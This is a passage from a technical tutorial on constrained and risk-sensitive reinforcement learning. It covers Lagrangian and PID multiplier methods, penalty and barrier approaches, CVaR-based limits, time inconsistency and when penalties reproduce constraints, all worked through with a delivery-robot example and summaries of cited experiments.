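Suppose the delivery robot's collision limit is 0.05, the step size is 20, and each batch has 100 deliveries. Assume the measured collision rates are exact and the robot always takes the best route for the current $\lambda$. It starts at $\lambda = 0$ on the short route, where each update adds 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1 to $\lambda$. After about 25 updates and 250 collisions, the robot switches to the middle route. Each update then subtracts 0.6, so $\lambda$ soon falls below 25 and the robot switches back to the short route.

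From then on, the robot alternates between the two routes and takes the short one in three batches out of eight, the same 37.5% as the best random policy. Its collision rate meets the limit when averaged over many batches, but in any one batch the rate is either 10% or 2%, so the final multiplier alone does not determine which policy to deploy.

Tessler and colleagues' Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) puts this adjustable multiplier into the reward, so the agent receives $r - \lambda c$. One value network estimates the future sum of this penalised reward. The value network learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each penalty. The multiplier's update uses the actual constraint, measured over whole episodes, so RCPO can limit quantities such as average torque even though the discounted sum of penalties in the reward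 only approximates them.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy, assuming that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted penalty also meets the original limit. For a robot with a torque limit, using no torque would minimize the penalty and meet the limit. The policy RCPO converges to may not earn the highest possible return.

RCPO and a fixed penalty both subtract a weighted measure of constraint violations from the reward. A person chooses the weight for a fixed penalty, while RCPO uses an algorithm to adjust it to meet a limit on violations.

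Tessler and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average torque. Each table cell lists the torque and then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
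| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

RCPO met the limit on three robots and exceeded it by less than 2 percentage points on the others. The fixed weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimmer and the humanoid, yet it stopped the half-cheetah from running at all. This is good evidence that one weight does not suit every task, but weaker evidence about how a carefully tuned weight would perform, because the only other values tested were 0.00001 and 100. The adjustable penalty can also do harm. On the walker, the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO.

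### When the rewards triple

Suppose the delivery company starts recording rewards in another currency, which triples them to 18, 24 and 30. Collision risks stay the same.

| Route | Value at K = 30 before | Value at K = 30 after | Meets a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 18 | yes |
| Middle | 7.4 | 23.4 | yes |
| Short | 7 | 27 | no |

A robot with the fixed penalty switches from the middle route to the short one and collides five times as often. Under the limit, the middle route remains the best single route, and the best random mixture of routes stays the same. Only the optimal multiplier changes, from 25 to 75.

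Tessler and colleagues call RCPO "reward agnostic" because rescaling the reward does not affect it. Rescaling leaves the solution unchanged, but it does affect how the algorithm reaches it. With the same step size, the delivery robot's multiplier needs about 75 updates to reach its new level, and the robot has 750 collisions during those updates instead of 250.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, measured this effect in a Safety Gym task by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. With identical settings, the three agents learned very differently, and with the largest rewards the multiplier had not reached its full value by the end of training. When Stooke and colleagues rescaled the influence of the cost on each policy update to match that of the reward, the learning curves were nearly identical.

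The scale of the reward can also shift within a single run, since an agent earns more as it gets better at its task. A penalty that suits the finished policy may be so large at the start that the agent learns only to avoid violations.

A limit on violations doesn't change with the reward, which is not always an advantage. If the rewards had tripled because the robot now carries urgent medicine, taking more risk might be justified. A fixed penalty would allow that extra risk automatically, whereas someone would have to raise the limit.

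### Oscillation and slow reactions

The delivery robot switches routes at once, but a neural network takes time to respond to a new penalty, which makes the swings larger. Stooke and colleagues explain the swings using control engineering. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. By then it is too high, and the agent loses reward by staying far below the limit until the multiplier has come down. In one of their tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

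Proofs of convergence do not rule this out. They typically require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so an agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

Engineers call a controller that responds only to accumulated past error an integral controller. Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which makes it a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

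$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running sum of these differences (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 60 to 30. The sum $I$ still grows by 5, but $\Delta$ drops from 35 to 5, so the penalty can fall before the cost reaches the limit. The $\partial$ term can raise the penalty when the cost is rising but still within the limit.

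In four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced violations during training over a wide range of $K_I$ values. A large $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The better controller has two more settings to choose.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes a further problem, in which the integral term grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a running average of the excess. But once training settles, this average is positive only if the cost is still above the limit. If the constraint needs a positive penalty to hold, the agent will therefore keep violating it slightly, an error that the ordinary sum is meant to remove.

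### Impossible limits and noisy measurements

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier would rise forever, so Tessler and colleagues allow for a cap on it. At the cap, the method works like a fixed penalty, and the agent may stay above the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's search handles this case better because it starts with the safest policy, while Lagrangian methods often start with no penalty.

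A separate cost also requires separate estimates. RCPO trains a single value network on $r - \lambda c$ instead of using two, but the network's predictions become outdated whenever $\lambda$ changes. Stooke and colleagues use separate networks for reward and cost because their multiplier can change quickly.

Rare violations make the multiplier's update unreliable. If the true collision rate is 5%, the rate measured over 100 deliveries has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Suppose instead that a plant operates exactly at its limit of one explosion in 10,000 batches, and the algorithm updates $\lambda$ after every 100 batches. In about 99 of every 100 updates, the measured rate will be zero and the penalty will fall. In the remaining one, the measured rate will typically be 1%, a hundred times the limit, and the penalty will rise sharply.

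### Penalties, barriers and trust regions

Several newer methods replace the slowly adjusted multiplier with a fixed function of the predicted cost. The simplest is the penalty on the excess over the limit. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization* (EPO), which *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) introduced, mixes a linear and a squared excess. With $F^+$ for the predicted excess, *CSPO* gives the penalty as

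$$\frac{1}{\mu}\Big(\alpha F^+ + (1-\alpha)(F^+)^2\Big).$$

The linear part of the penalty dominates just above the limit, and the squared part dominates for large violations. A small network sets the mixture $\alpha$, and $\mu$ decreases during training to make the whole penalty stronger.

Trust-region methods instead choose each new policy from a set close to the current one, because predictions of return and cost are reliable only there. If the current policy is far above the limit, this set may contain no policy that meets it, and the update has no solution. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by allowing the new policy to exceed the limit but penalising the excess, so every starting policy has a valid next step. As with other penalties on the excess, the penalty weight must be at least as large as the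 largest optimal multiplier, so the designer still needs a rough idea of that multiplier.

With a large enough weight, the violation provably never increases from one update to the next. The steps this guarantee requires can be very small, so the practical algorithm uses an ordinary trust region instead. The strict guarantee therefore applies only to the idealised algorithm.

Other methods respond before the agent reaches the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for staying below it. With $x$ for the predicted cost minus the limit, they subtract $\eta\,P(x)$ from the objective, where

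$$P(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

Below the limit, $P$ is negative, so subtracting it gives the agent a bonus. The bonus never exceeds $\eta\alpha$, which discourages the agent from becoming ever more cautious. Hazra and colleagues state that any $\eta$ at least as large as the optimal multiplier preserves the constrained solution. Strictly, their formula does so only when $\eta$ equals the multiplier. With a larger $\eta$, the bonus for moving slightly below the limit exceeds the lost reward. If $\eta$ is twice the multiplier, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the trade-off between reward and cost is constant, the agent settles about 0.35 below the limit, which is a small loss given their cost limit of 25.

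In speed-limit tasks for simulated robots, two other constrained methods got higher reward than the proposed method on the ant and half-cheetah robots, but they exceeded the limit, while the proposed method stayed within it.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit. If $g$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the barrier is $-\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g)$ until $g$ reaches $-1/\tau^2$. From there it continues as a straight line of slope $\tau$, because the logarithm would become infinite at the limit. For $\tau = 10$, the slope is 0.1 at a distance of 1 from the limit, 1 at a distance of 0.1, and 10 from a distance of 0.01 onwards.

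The slope acts as the multiplier, so an agent can still exceed the limit if the constraint needs a multiplier above $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ prevents this and reduces the return lost to the barrier. Yang and colleagues add a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost. As written, the formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so it does not distinguish actions that raise the cost from those that lower it.

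The experiments tested the method on four robots with speed limits, with six runs per method. The cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained agent. Each table cell gives the average return, then the cost with its 95% confidence interval.

| Robot (cost limit) | Lagrangian TRPO | EPO | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,307; 259 ± 40 | 1,119; 218 ± 62 | 1,342; 239 ± 3 |
| Walker (333) | 2,785; 295 ± 61 | 2,672; 318 ± 12 | 3,572; 313 ± 18 |
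| Ant (465) | 3,444; 467 ± 110 | 2,975; 442 ± 20 | 3,752; 449 ± 8 |
| Half-cheetah (450) | 3,303; 515 ± 294 | 2,680; 429 ± 18 | 3,747; 432 ± 16 |

The barrier method met all four limits on average and earned the highest return of the three in every task. EPO also met the limits but earned less. The Lagrangian agent exceeded three of the limits, though only slightly on the hopper and the ant. Its average returns on those two robots were not far behind, and the clearest difference is how much the costs varied between runs. On the half-cheetah, the interval for the Lagrangian cost was about 18 times as wide.

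A barrier alone does not explain the result, because an older barrier method, IPO, exceeded the limit on three of the four robots. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a plain Lagrangian method but not with the PID version, which was designed to reduce the same oscillation.

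## Limiting rare severe violations instead of the average

Two delivery robots each have an expected cost of 1 per delivery. One scrapes a kerb on every delivery, at a cost of 1. The other does no damage in 95% of its deliveries and damage with a cost of 20 in the remaining 5%. A penalty weight of $K$ lowers both expected returns by $K$, and a limit on the expected cost accepts both robots or rejects both. Over the worst 5% of deliveries, however, the average cost is 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second.

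Whether the designer should care depends on the damage. If the damage is to paint and the company pays for repairs, only the average matters. If a cost of 20 stands for an injury, the designer could decide that 20 is too low and record the injury as 40, and an ordinary penalty would then favour the steady robot. This works when a single event causes the harm. It is harder when harm builds up over many small steps, as with a radiation dose, because no single step has a cost that the designer could correct.

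### Six ways to summarise a random cost

The table gives the usual summaries of the total cost $C$ of one delivery, with $\alpha = 0.95$. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) defines all of them except the worst case.

| Measure | Definition | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]$ | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}[(C - \mathbb{E}[C])^2]$ | 0 | 19 |
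| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ | 1 | 2.8 |
| Worst case | highest possible $C$ | 1 | 20 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | smallest $x$ with $\Pr(C \le x) \ge \alpha$ | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average of the worst $1-\alpha$ of episodes | 1 | 20 |

Variance distinguishes the two robots, but using it to measure risk also penalizes costs that are below average. A robot with a cost of 1 in half its deliveries and 0 in the rest never has a higher cost than the steady robot, yet its variance is 0.25.

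Exponential utility gives high costs more than proportional weight. For small $\beta$ it is roughly the expected cost plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst-case cost. At $\beta = 0.5$, the erratic robot's value is already 14. For rewards, a negative $\beta$ expresses caution, and García and Fernández use both sign conventions. Prashanth and Fu point out that a limit on a risk measure may mean more to a practitioner than a value of $\beta$.

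A worst-case criterion ignores probability, so it would treat a one-in-a-million accident like a daily one. García and Fernández repeat an example where the criterion seems sensible. One policy always earns 310, while another earns 311 on average but sometimes only 44, and it seems worth giving up 1 on average to avoid the 44. But they also describe a test on a simulated cliff in which a worst-case learner was so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good.

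VaR ranks the two robots in the wrong order. Exactly 95% of the erratic robot's deliveries have zero cost, so its VaR is 0, however bad the remaining 5% are. The VaR of a total cost can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Two independent erratic robots have a 9.75% chance of at least one accident, so the VaR of their total cost is 20, although each robot's VaR is 0. The CVaR of a total cost never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. This is one of four properties that make a risk measure "coherent". The other three are that the measure doesn't fall when costs rise, scales in proportion when costs change units, and increases by any constant added to the costs.

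### Calculating CVaR

Prashanth and Fu define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions, but the erratic robot's VaR is 0, so the formula would average over every delivery and return 1. A more general formula avoids the problem:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t\left\{\, t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ C - t)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

One can read $t$ as money set aside before each delivery. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the formula multiplies any damage beyond that amount by $1/0.05 = 20$ and finds the $t$ that minimizes the expected total of the money set aside and the multiplied damage.

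For the steady robot, any $t$ up to 1 gives $t + 20(1 - t) = 20 - 19t$, and any larger $t$ gives $t$ itself. The minimum is 1, at $t = 1$. For the erratic robot, any $t$ between 0 and 20 gives

$$t + 20 \times 0.05 \times (20 - t) = 20,$$

and values outside that range give more, so its CVaR is 20.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters because CVaR averages over the tail. A third robot that causes damage of 1,000 in one delivery out of a thousand has the same expected cost as the erratic robot, 1, and the same CVaR at the 95% level, 20. At the 99% level, its CVaR is 100, while the erratic robot's is still 20.

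Optimised certainty equivalents generalise the formula by replacing the steep charge for excess damage with another function $g$:

$$\rho(C) = \min_t\big\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[g(C - t)] \big\}$$

With $g(u) = \max(0,u)/(1-\alpha)$, this is CVaR. With $g(u) = (e^{\beta u} - 1)/\beta$, it is the exponential utility in the table.

### Risk in the return or risk in the violations

A designer can apply any of these measures to the return, to the return after a penalty, or to the violation cost alone. For the three delivery routes, where $C$ is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, the averages over the worst 5% of deliveries are:

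| Route | Return | Return minus 10 per collision | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Short | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The return on each route never varies, so a risk-averse criterion on the return chooses the short route with its 10% collision probability. On the penalised return, the same criterion chooses the long route. An expected-return learner with the same penalty weight of 10 would have taken the short one, so risk aversion has the same effect here as a much larger penalty. But the choice still depends on the scale of the reward, and the long route would come last if the rewards tripled. Ordinary bad luck in the task, such as a late parcel, would also count as risk. A limit of 0.5 on the tail of the violation cost allows only the long and middle routes, and the robot takes the middle one at any reward scale.

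The last column also shows that a tail criterion differs from a limit on the violation probability only if some violations are worse than others. For a 0/1 cost, CVaR is the violation probability divided by $1-\alpha$, capped at 1, so a CVaR limit of 0.5 is equivalent to a limit of 2.5% on the collision probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki found with their feed tank that a policy with low variance can have a high violation probability. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which variance is lower where the danger is greater. A gambler wins or loses one dollar per bet with equal probability and has to stop at zero. Over three bets, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar has a 62.5% probability of going bankrupt, and the variance of the final fortune is 2. A gambler who starts with 4 dollars cannot go bankrupt, but the variance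 is 3. Di Castro and colleagues conclude that VaR and CVaR are arguably unsuitable here too. Their argument applies to measures of how the gambler's winnings vary. CVaR would rank the two gamblers correctly if it were applied to a separate cost of 1 for bankruptcy.

García and Fernández classify methods by how risk enters the objective, not by the quantity it describes. Half of their classification covers changed objectives, which they divide into worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria, constrained criteria and measures from finance such as VaR. Every group includes risk criteria on the return. The penalised return has no group of its own, because a penalty is part of the reward. A limit on the violation cost is a constrained criterion, but they list Geibel and Wysotzki's method as risk-sensitive because its algorithm maximises a weighted sum of return and risk. Most of the constrained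 methods in the survey limit the return or its variance, which García and Fernández consider unsuitable for most risky tasks.

### How an agent learns from the tail

The most direct method is to sample the tail. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm sorts them by total cost, sets $t$ to the cost at the edge of the worst 5%, and makes the actions in those episodes less likely. The direction of the change comes from a rule that Di Castro and colleagues state for any function of an episode's total. For the excess over a fixed $t$, it reads

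$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C-t)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max(0, C-t)\sum_k \nabla \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\Big],$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Episodes that cost less than $t$ contribute nothing.

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, replace the sharp cut-off with graded weights. They rank each batch of 30 complete episodes by total reward and give the worse ones more influence. Every episode counts, but under their "pessimistic" setting, one near the bottom 5% counts about five times as much as one near the top 5%. In six Safety Gym tasks, with five runs each, such settings reduced cost and increased total reward when violations carried a fixed penalty. With a cost limit, the agents earned more reward at the permitted cost than risk-neutral ones did. Neither version limits the tail of the cost,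 because the fixed-penalty version applies the risk criterion to the penalised return and the version with a limit still constrains the expected cost.

Other methods train a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole distribution of future returns or costs from a state, for example as a list of quantiles. The agent can then compute CVaR before it acts. Such a critic learns from all episodes, including those with low costs, but the accuracy of its tail predictions is still limited by the rare events in its training data. According to García and Fernández, an early version had proved effective only in a problem with 14 states. Di Castro and colleagues train a simpler risk critic that predicts a single risk value. They use completed stretches of experience as its targets because the usual step-by-step updates work for only a few risk measures.

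The third approach learns $t$ along with the policy. The algorithm holds $t$ fixed while it trains the policy to reduce the excess $\max(0, C-t)$. It then raises $t$ if more than 5% of episodes have a cost above $t$, lowers $t$ if fewer do, and continues training. Because the excess depends on the episode's total cost, the agent must also observe the cost so far, which is another use of state augmentation.

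### A constrained method based on optimised certainty equivalents

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) learn $t$ together with a Lagrange multiplier. Their framework allows a risk measure in the objective, the constraints or both. In the experiments, the agent maximises its expected return, and only the constraint uses CVaR.

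They apply CVaR to single time steps instead of whole episodes. Pool the steps of all episodes, with later steps discounted, and average the measured quantity $v$, such as speed, over the worst fraction of that pool. This average must stay below the limit $d$. Because the excess $\max(0, v - t)$ is now available at every step, an ordinary learning algorithm can use it as part of the reward, without a record of the cost so far:

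$$r + \lambda\left(d - t - \frac{\max(0,\ v - t)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on this reward with $t$ and $\lambda$ fixed. Lee and colleagues use PPO.
2. Run the new policy and measure how far the tail is from the limit.
3. Adjust $\lambda$ to enforce the limit, and move $t$ towards the edge of the worst fraction of steps.

For any fixed $t$, the problem is a CMDP with altered rewards and costs. Lee and colleagues prove that the multiplier method then matches the original constrained problem, apart from a small error due to the neural network. The proof requires bounded rewards and, for every $t$ in some interval around the best value, a policy that meets the limits with a margin. Nobody knows this interval in practice, so the starting value of $t$ is a guess. Their convergence proof also assumes that step 1 comes close to the best policy and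 that the objective changes smoothly with $t$ and $\lambda$. It guarantees only that the method gets near a point where small changes bring little improvement, and halving the tolerance can multiply the bound on the number of iterations by 256.

When the criterion measures single steps, it approaches the worst value at any time as the tail fraction shrinks towards zero, so discounting no longer hides late violations. But it can't distinguish the two robots from the start of this section. Suppose each unit of damage is one violating step in a delivery of 100 steps. The steady robot violates the constraint in one step of every delivery, and the erratic robot does so in 20 steps of every twentieth delivery. Both spend 1% of their steps in violation, so without discounting, every risk measure on single steps gives them the same value.

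Lee and colleagues tested the method in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and added small random disturbances to every action. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot had to avoid hazards. The table gives the means over the last ten episodes.

| Task | Cost, plain PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
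| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method eliminated all recorded violations, but in the Button task it also cut the reward by about nine tenths. Ten episodes without violations are also too few to show that violations are rare. The table cannot show that CVaR is better than an expected-cost limit either. The violation measure was 0 or 1 at each step, so the CVaR limit was equivalent to a stricter limit on the frequency of violations, and plain PPO had no constraint. Lee and colleagues compare their zero-violation results with published results for other constrained versions of PPO, none of which reached zero, but they did not run those methods themselves.

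Speed limits for simulated running robots were a better test of the tail, because speed varies continuously. $t$ and $\lambda$ settled around steady values, and rewards became more stable during training. The final $t$ matched the upper quantile of the robot's speeds over 100 episodes, as expected from the theory, which shows that the algorithm identifies the tail it is meant to control. Training took between 5 and 18 million steps across the experiments, and the step sizes for $t$ and $\lambda$ needed careful tuning.

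### Too few bad episodes, and good ones that don't count

Rare accidents distort a measured CVaR, as they do a measured collision rate. About 21% of the time, a batch of 30 episodes contains no accident by the erratic robot, and the estimated CVaR is 0. For the robot that causes damage of 1,000 once in a thousand deliveries, a batch of 100 gives an estimate of 0 about nine times in ten. If the batch contains one accident, the estimate is 200, ten times the true value.

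If a simulator is available, importance sampling can make the estimate less noisy. For example, the designer can make accidents ten times as frequent and count each as a tenth of an accident, which keeps the average correct. Prashanth and Fu consider a technique of this kind necessary for CVaR, but they wrote in 2022 that no reinforcement learning algorithm both used one and had a proof of convergence.

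The cut-off at $t$ causes a different problem when the criterion applies to the return. Suppose an untrained robot delivers its parcel in one episode out of ten, for a reward of 10, and earns nothing in the other nine. The worst 5% of episodes all earn 0, and so does the episode at the edge of the tail. The shortfall is therefore zero everywhere, and so is the gradient. The robot learns nothing from its successes and may never learn to deliver.

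Graded weights like those of Markowitz and colleagues avoid this because successful episodes keep some influence. A designer can also start with the average over all episodes and gradually narrow it to the worst ones. A simpler solution is a separate criterion that applies the tail measure only to the violation cost, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The agent then still maximises its average return and learns the task from every episode.

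### Plans that look wrong midway

Suppose that in 5% of deliveries the robot finds its street covered in ice. It can take a detour, which always costs 10, or cross the ice, which costs 20 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The other 95% of deliveries cost nothing. Before setting out, the robot compares the averages over the worst 5% of all deliveries:

- The detour costs 10 in every icy delivery, so the CVaR is 10.
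- Crossing costs 20 in 2% of all deliveries, so the CVaR is 0.02 × 20 / 0.05 = 8.

At the start, the better plan is to cross the ice. When the robot arrives at the ice, it applies the same criterion to the remaining costs. The worst 5% of crossings all have a cost of 20, while the detour has a cost of 10, so the robot now prefers the detour. This reversal is called time inconsistency. Minimizing expected cost doesn't cause it, because the average cost over whole episodes is the weighted average of the average costs for each situation the robot could reach midway.

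In the plan made at the start, the icy deliveries fill the whole tail, so only their average cost matters. Even a cautious designer therefore gets a robot that is risk-neutral on the ice. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) cites an investment problem with the same effect and calls the resulting preferences irrational. That seems too strong, because a company that has promised a limit on the worst 5% of its deliveries should follow the original plan. However, someone responsible for each icy crossing as it happens has reason to prefer the detour.

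One remedy is to use a "dynamic" risk measure, which is applied again at every step, instead of a "static" one. The robot then values crossing at 20 and the detour at 10, both before setting out and at the ice, so it always takes the detour. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* combines such a measure with deep Q-learning, and *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also adopts dynamic measures for this reason. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), however, dynamic measures can be much more conservative than static ones and are harder to interpret. The value of 20 for crossing describes the worst 5% of the worst 5%, so a regulator can't use it to set a limit on the worst 5% of deliveries.

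The alternative is to keep the static criterion and make the robot follow its original plan. The robot needs a record of the past, because the right action on the ice depends on how common and how bad the other deliveries are, and on any damage already done. One popular algorithm stores a changing risk level with the state. At the ice, the robot would average over all outcomes instead of the worst 5%, which reproduces the original choice. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this algorithm can miss the optimal policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. The underlying decomposition does give the correct CVaR for a fixed policy, so a designer can use it to measure a policy's tail risk but can't rely on it to find the best policy.

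## When the two formulations yield the same policy

Lagrangian methods search for a penalty weight that makes the agent meet its limit. It is tempting to conclude that every constrained problem has such a weight, and that a designer who knew it could drop the limit and use an ordinary penalty. With $d$ as the limit on the expected cost, the argument goes like this:

1. For any weight $K$, find the highest possible value of $\mathbb{E}[R] - K\,\mathbb{E}[C]$ and add $Kd$. The sum can't be lower than the best return within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit pays at most $Kd$ in penalties.
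2. At some weight $K^\star$, the sum equals the best return within the limit.
3. The best policy within the limit is therefore one of the best policies for the ordinary problem with weight $K^\star$.
4. So an agent that solves the ordinary problem with weight $K^\star$ finds the best policy within the limit.

Step 1 always holds, and step 2 holds under mild conditions if the agent may choose at random. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 does not follow, because several policies can be equally good at $K^\star$, and some of them may break the limit.

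### A tie at the right weight

Under its 5% limit, the delivery robot earns the most, 8.75 on average, by taking the short route in 37.5% of deliveries and the middle route in the rest.

| K | Best route | Best penalised return | Plus 0.05K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | Short | 9 | 9.5 |
| 25 | Short or middle | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 50 | Middle | 7 | 9.5 |
| 100 | Middle or long | 6 | 11 |

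The last column reaches its minimum of 8.75 at $K = 25$, as step 2 requires. At that weight, the short route is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the middle route 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so every mixture of the two is also worth 7.5. Maximising the penalised return therefore doesn't ensure that the robot takes the short route in 37.5% of deliveries. Always taking the short route causes twice as many collisions as the limit allows, while never taking it gives up 0.75 of reward. Any other weight leads to a single route or, at 100, to a tie between the middle and long routes.

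### Szepesvári's argument

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls step 4 the "scalarization fallacy", after scalarisation, the merging of several objectives into one number by a weighted sum. The argument uses the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(p_0 + \gamma\,p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots\big),$$

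where $p_t$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. For the delivery robot, which makes one choice per episode, the occupancy measure gives the shares of the three routes. The expected return is a weighted sum of the shares, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and so is the expected cost.

With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The penalised return is linear in the occupancy measure, so at least one corner maximises it. An unconstrained decision problem therefore has an optimal deterministic policy. A limit on the cost cuts through the polytope and creates new corners, one of which is the robot's 37.5% mixture. If every optimal policy within the limit is randomised, an algorithm that solves the penalised problem and returns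 a deterministic policy gives a wrong answer at every penalty weight.

With $n$ limits, there is always an optimal policy that chooses actions at random in at most $n$ states.

The best constrained policy can also depend on where episodes start, whereas in an unconstrained problem one policy is best from every starting state. In Szepesvári's example, an agent in the left of two states can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 in the main reward and −1 in a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. Episodes that start on the right earn 1 in both rewards, and only the first step counts. If a share $\beta$ of episodes, at least half, starts on the left, the best policy stays there with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. This probability is 0 for $\beta = 0.5$, 0.75 for $\beta = 0.8$, and 1 if every episode starts on the left.

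Similarly, suppose half of the delivery robot's deliveries start from a second depot whose only route is collision-free. The robot can then always take the short route from the first depot and still collide in only 5% of all deliveries. People who live along the short route might not agree that this meets the limit, because the robot collides in 10% of its deliveries there.

### Equal values without equal policies

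Paternain, Chamon and colleagues appear to contradict Szepesvári in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). The duality gap is the difference between the lowest sum in step 1 and the best return within the limit. They prove that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. They also write that the constrained and penalised problems are then equivalent.

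Their proof uses how the best return changes with the limit. The delivery robot's best return is 6 for a limit of 0, 8 for a limit of 0.02 and 10 for a limit of 0.10, and is linear in between. The two line segments have slopes of 100 and 25, which are the weights at which the robot switches routes. The curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points, because for any two policies there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. At every point there is therefore a line that touches the curve and never passes below it. The slope of that line is the weight $K^\star$.

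For a limit of 5%, the line has a slope of 25 and touches the curve from 2% to 10%. The same weight is therefore correct for limits of 3% and 9%, and the robot can't determine from the weight which limit the designer chose. The theorem establishes step 2, and Szepesvári objects to step 4.

Two years later, the same four researchers stated in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that the best constrained policies are only a subset of the best penalised policies at $K^\star$. In their example, an agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of places 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in place 0, which it has to leave after each step. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between the two available actions with equal probability.

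Under a weighted reward, the agent receives 1 for each step in place 0, $\lambda_1$ in place 1 and $\lambda_2$ in place 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to place 0 every second step, which leaves too little time for the other two. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that place forever. If both weights equal 1, which are the correct values, the agent receives the same reward at every step, so every policy is optimal and the reward gives no basis for choosing among them.

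Step 2 can fail too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and plans for the worst case. The duality gap is then positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Where a penalty does reproduce the limit

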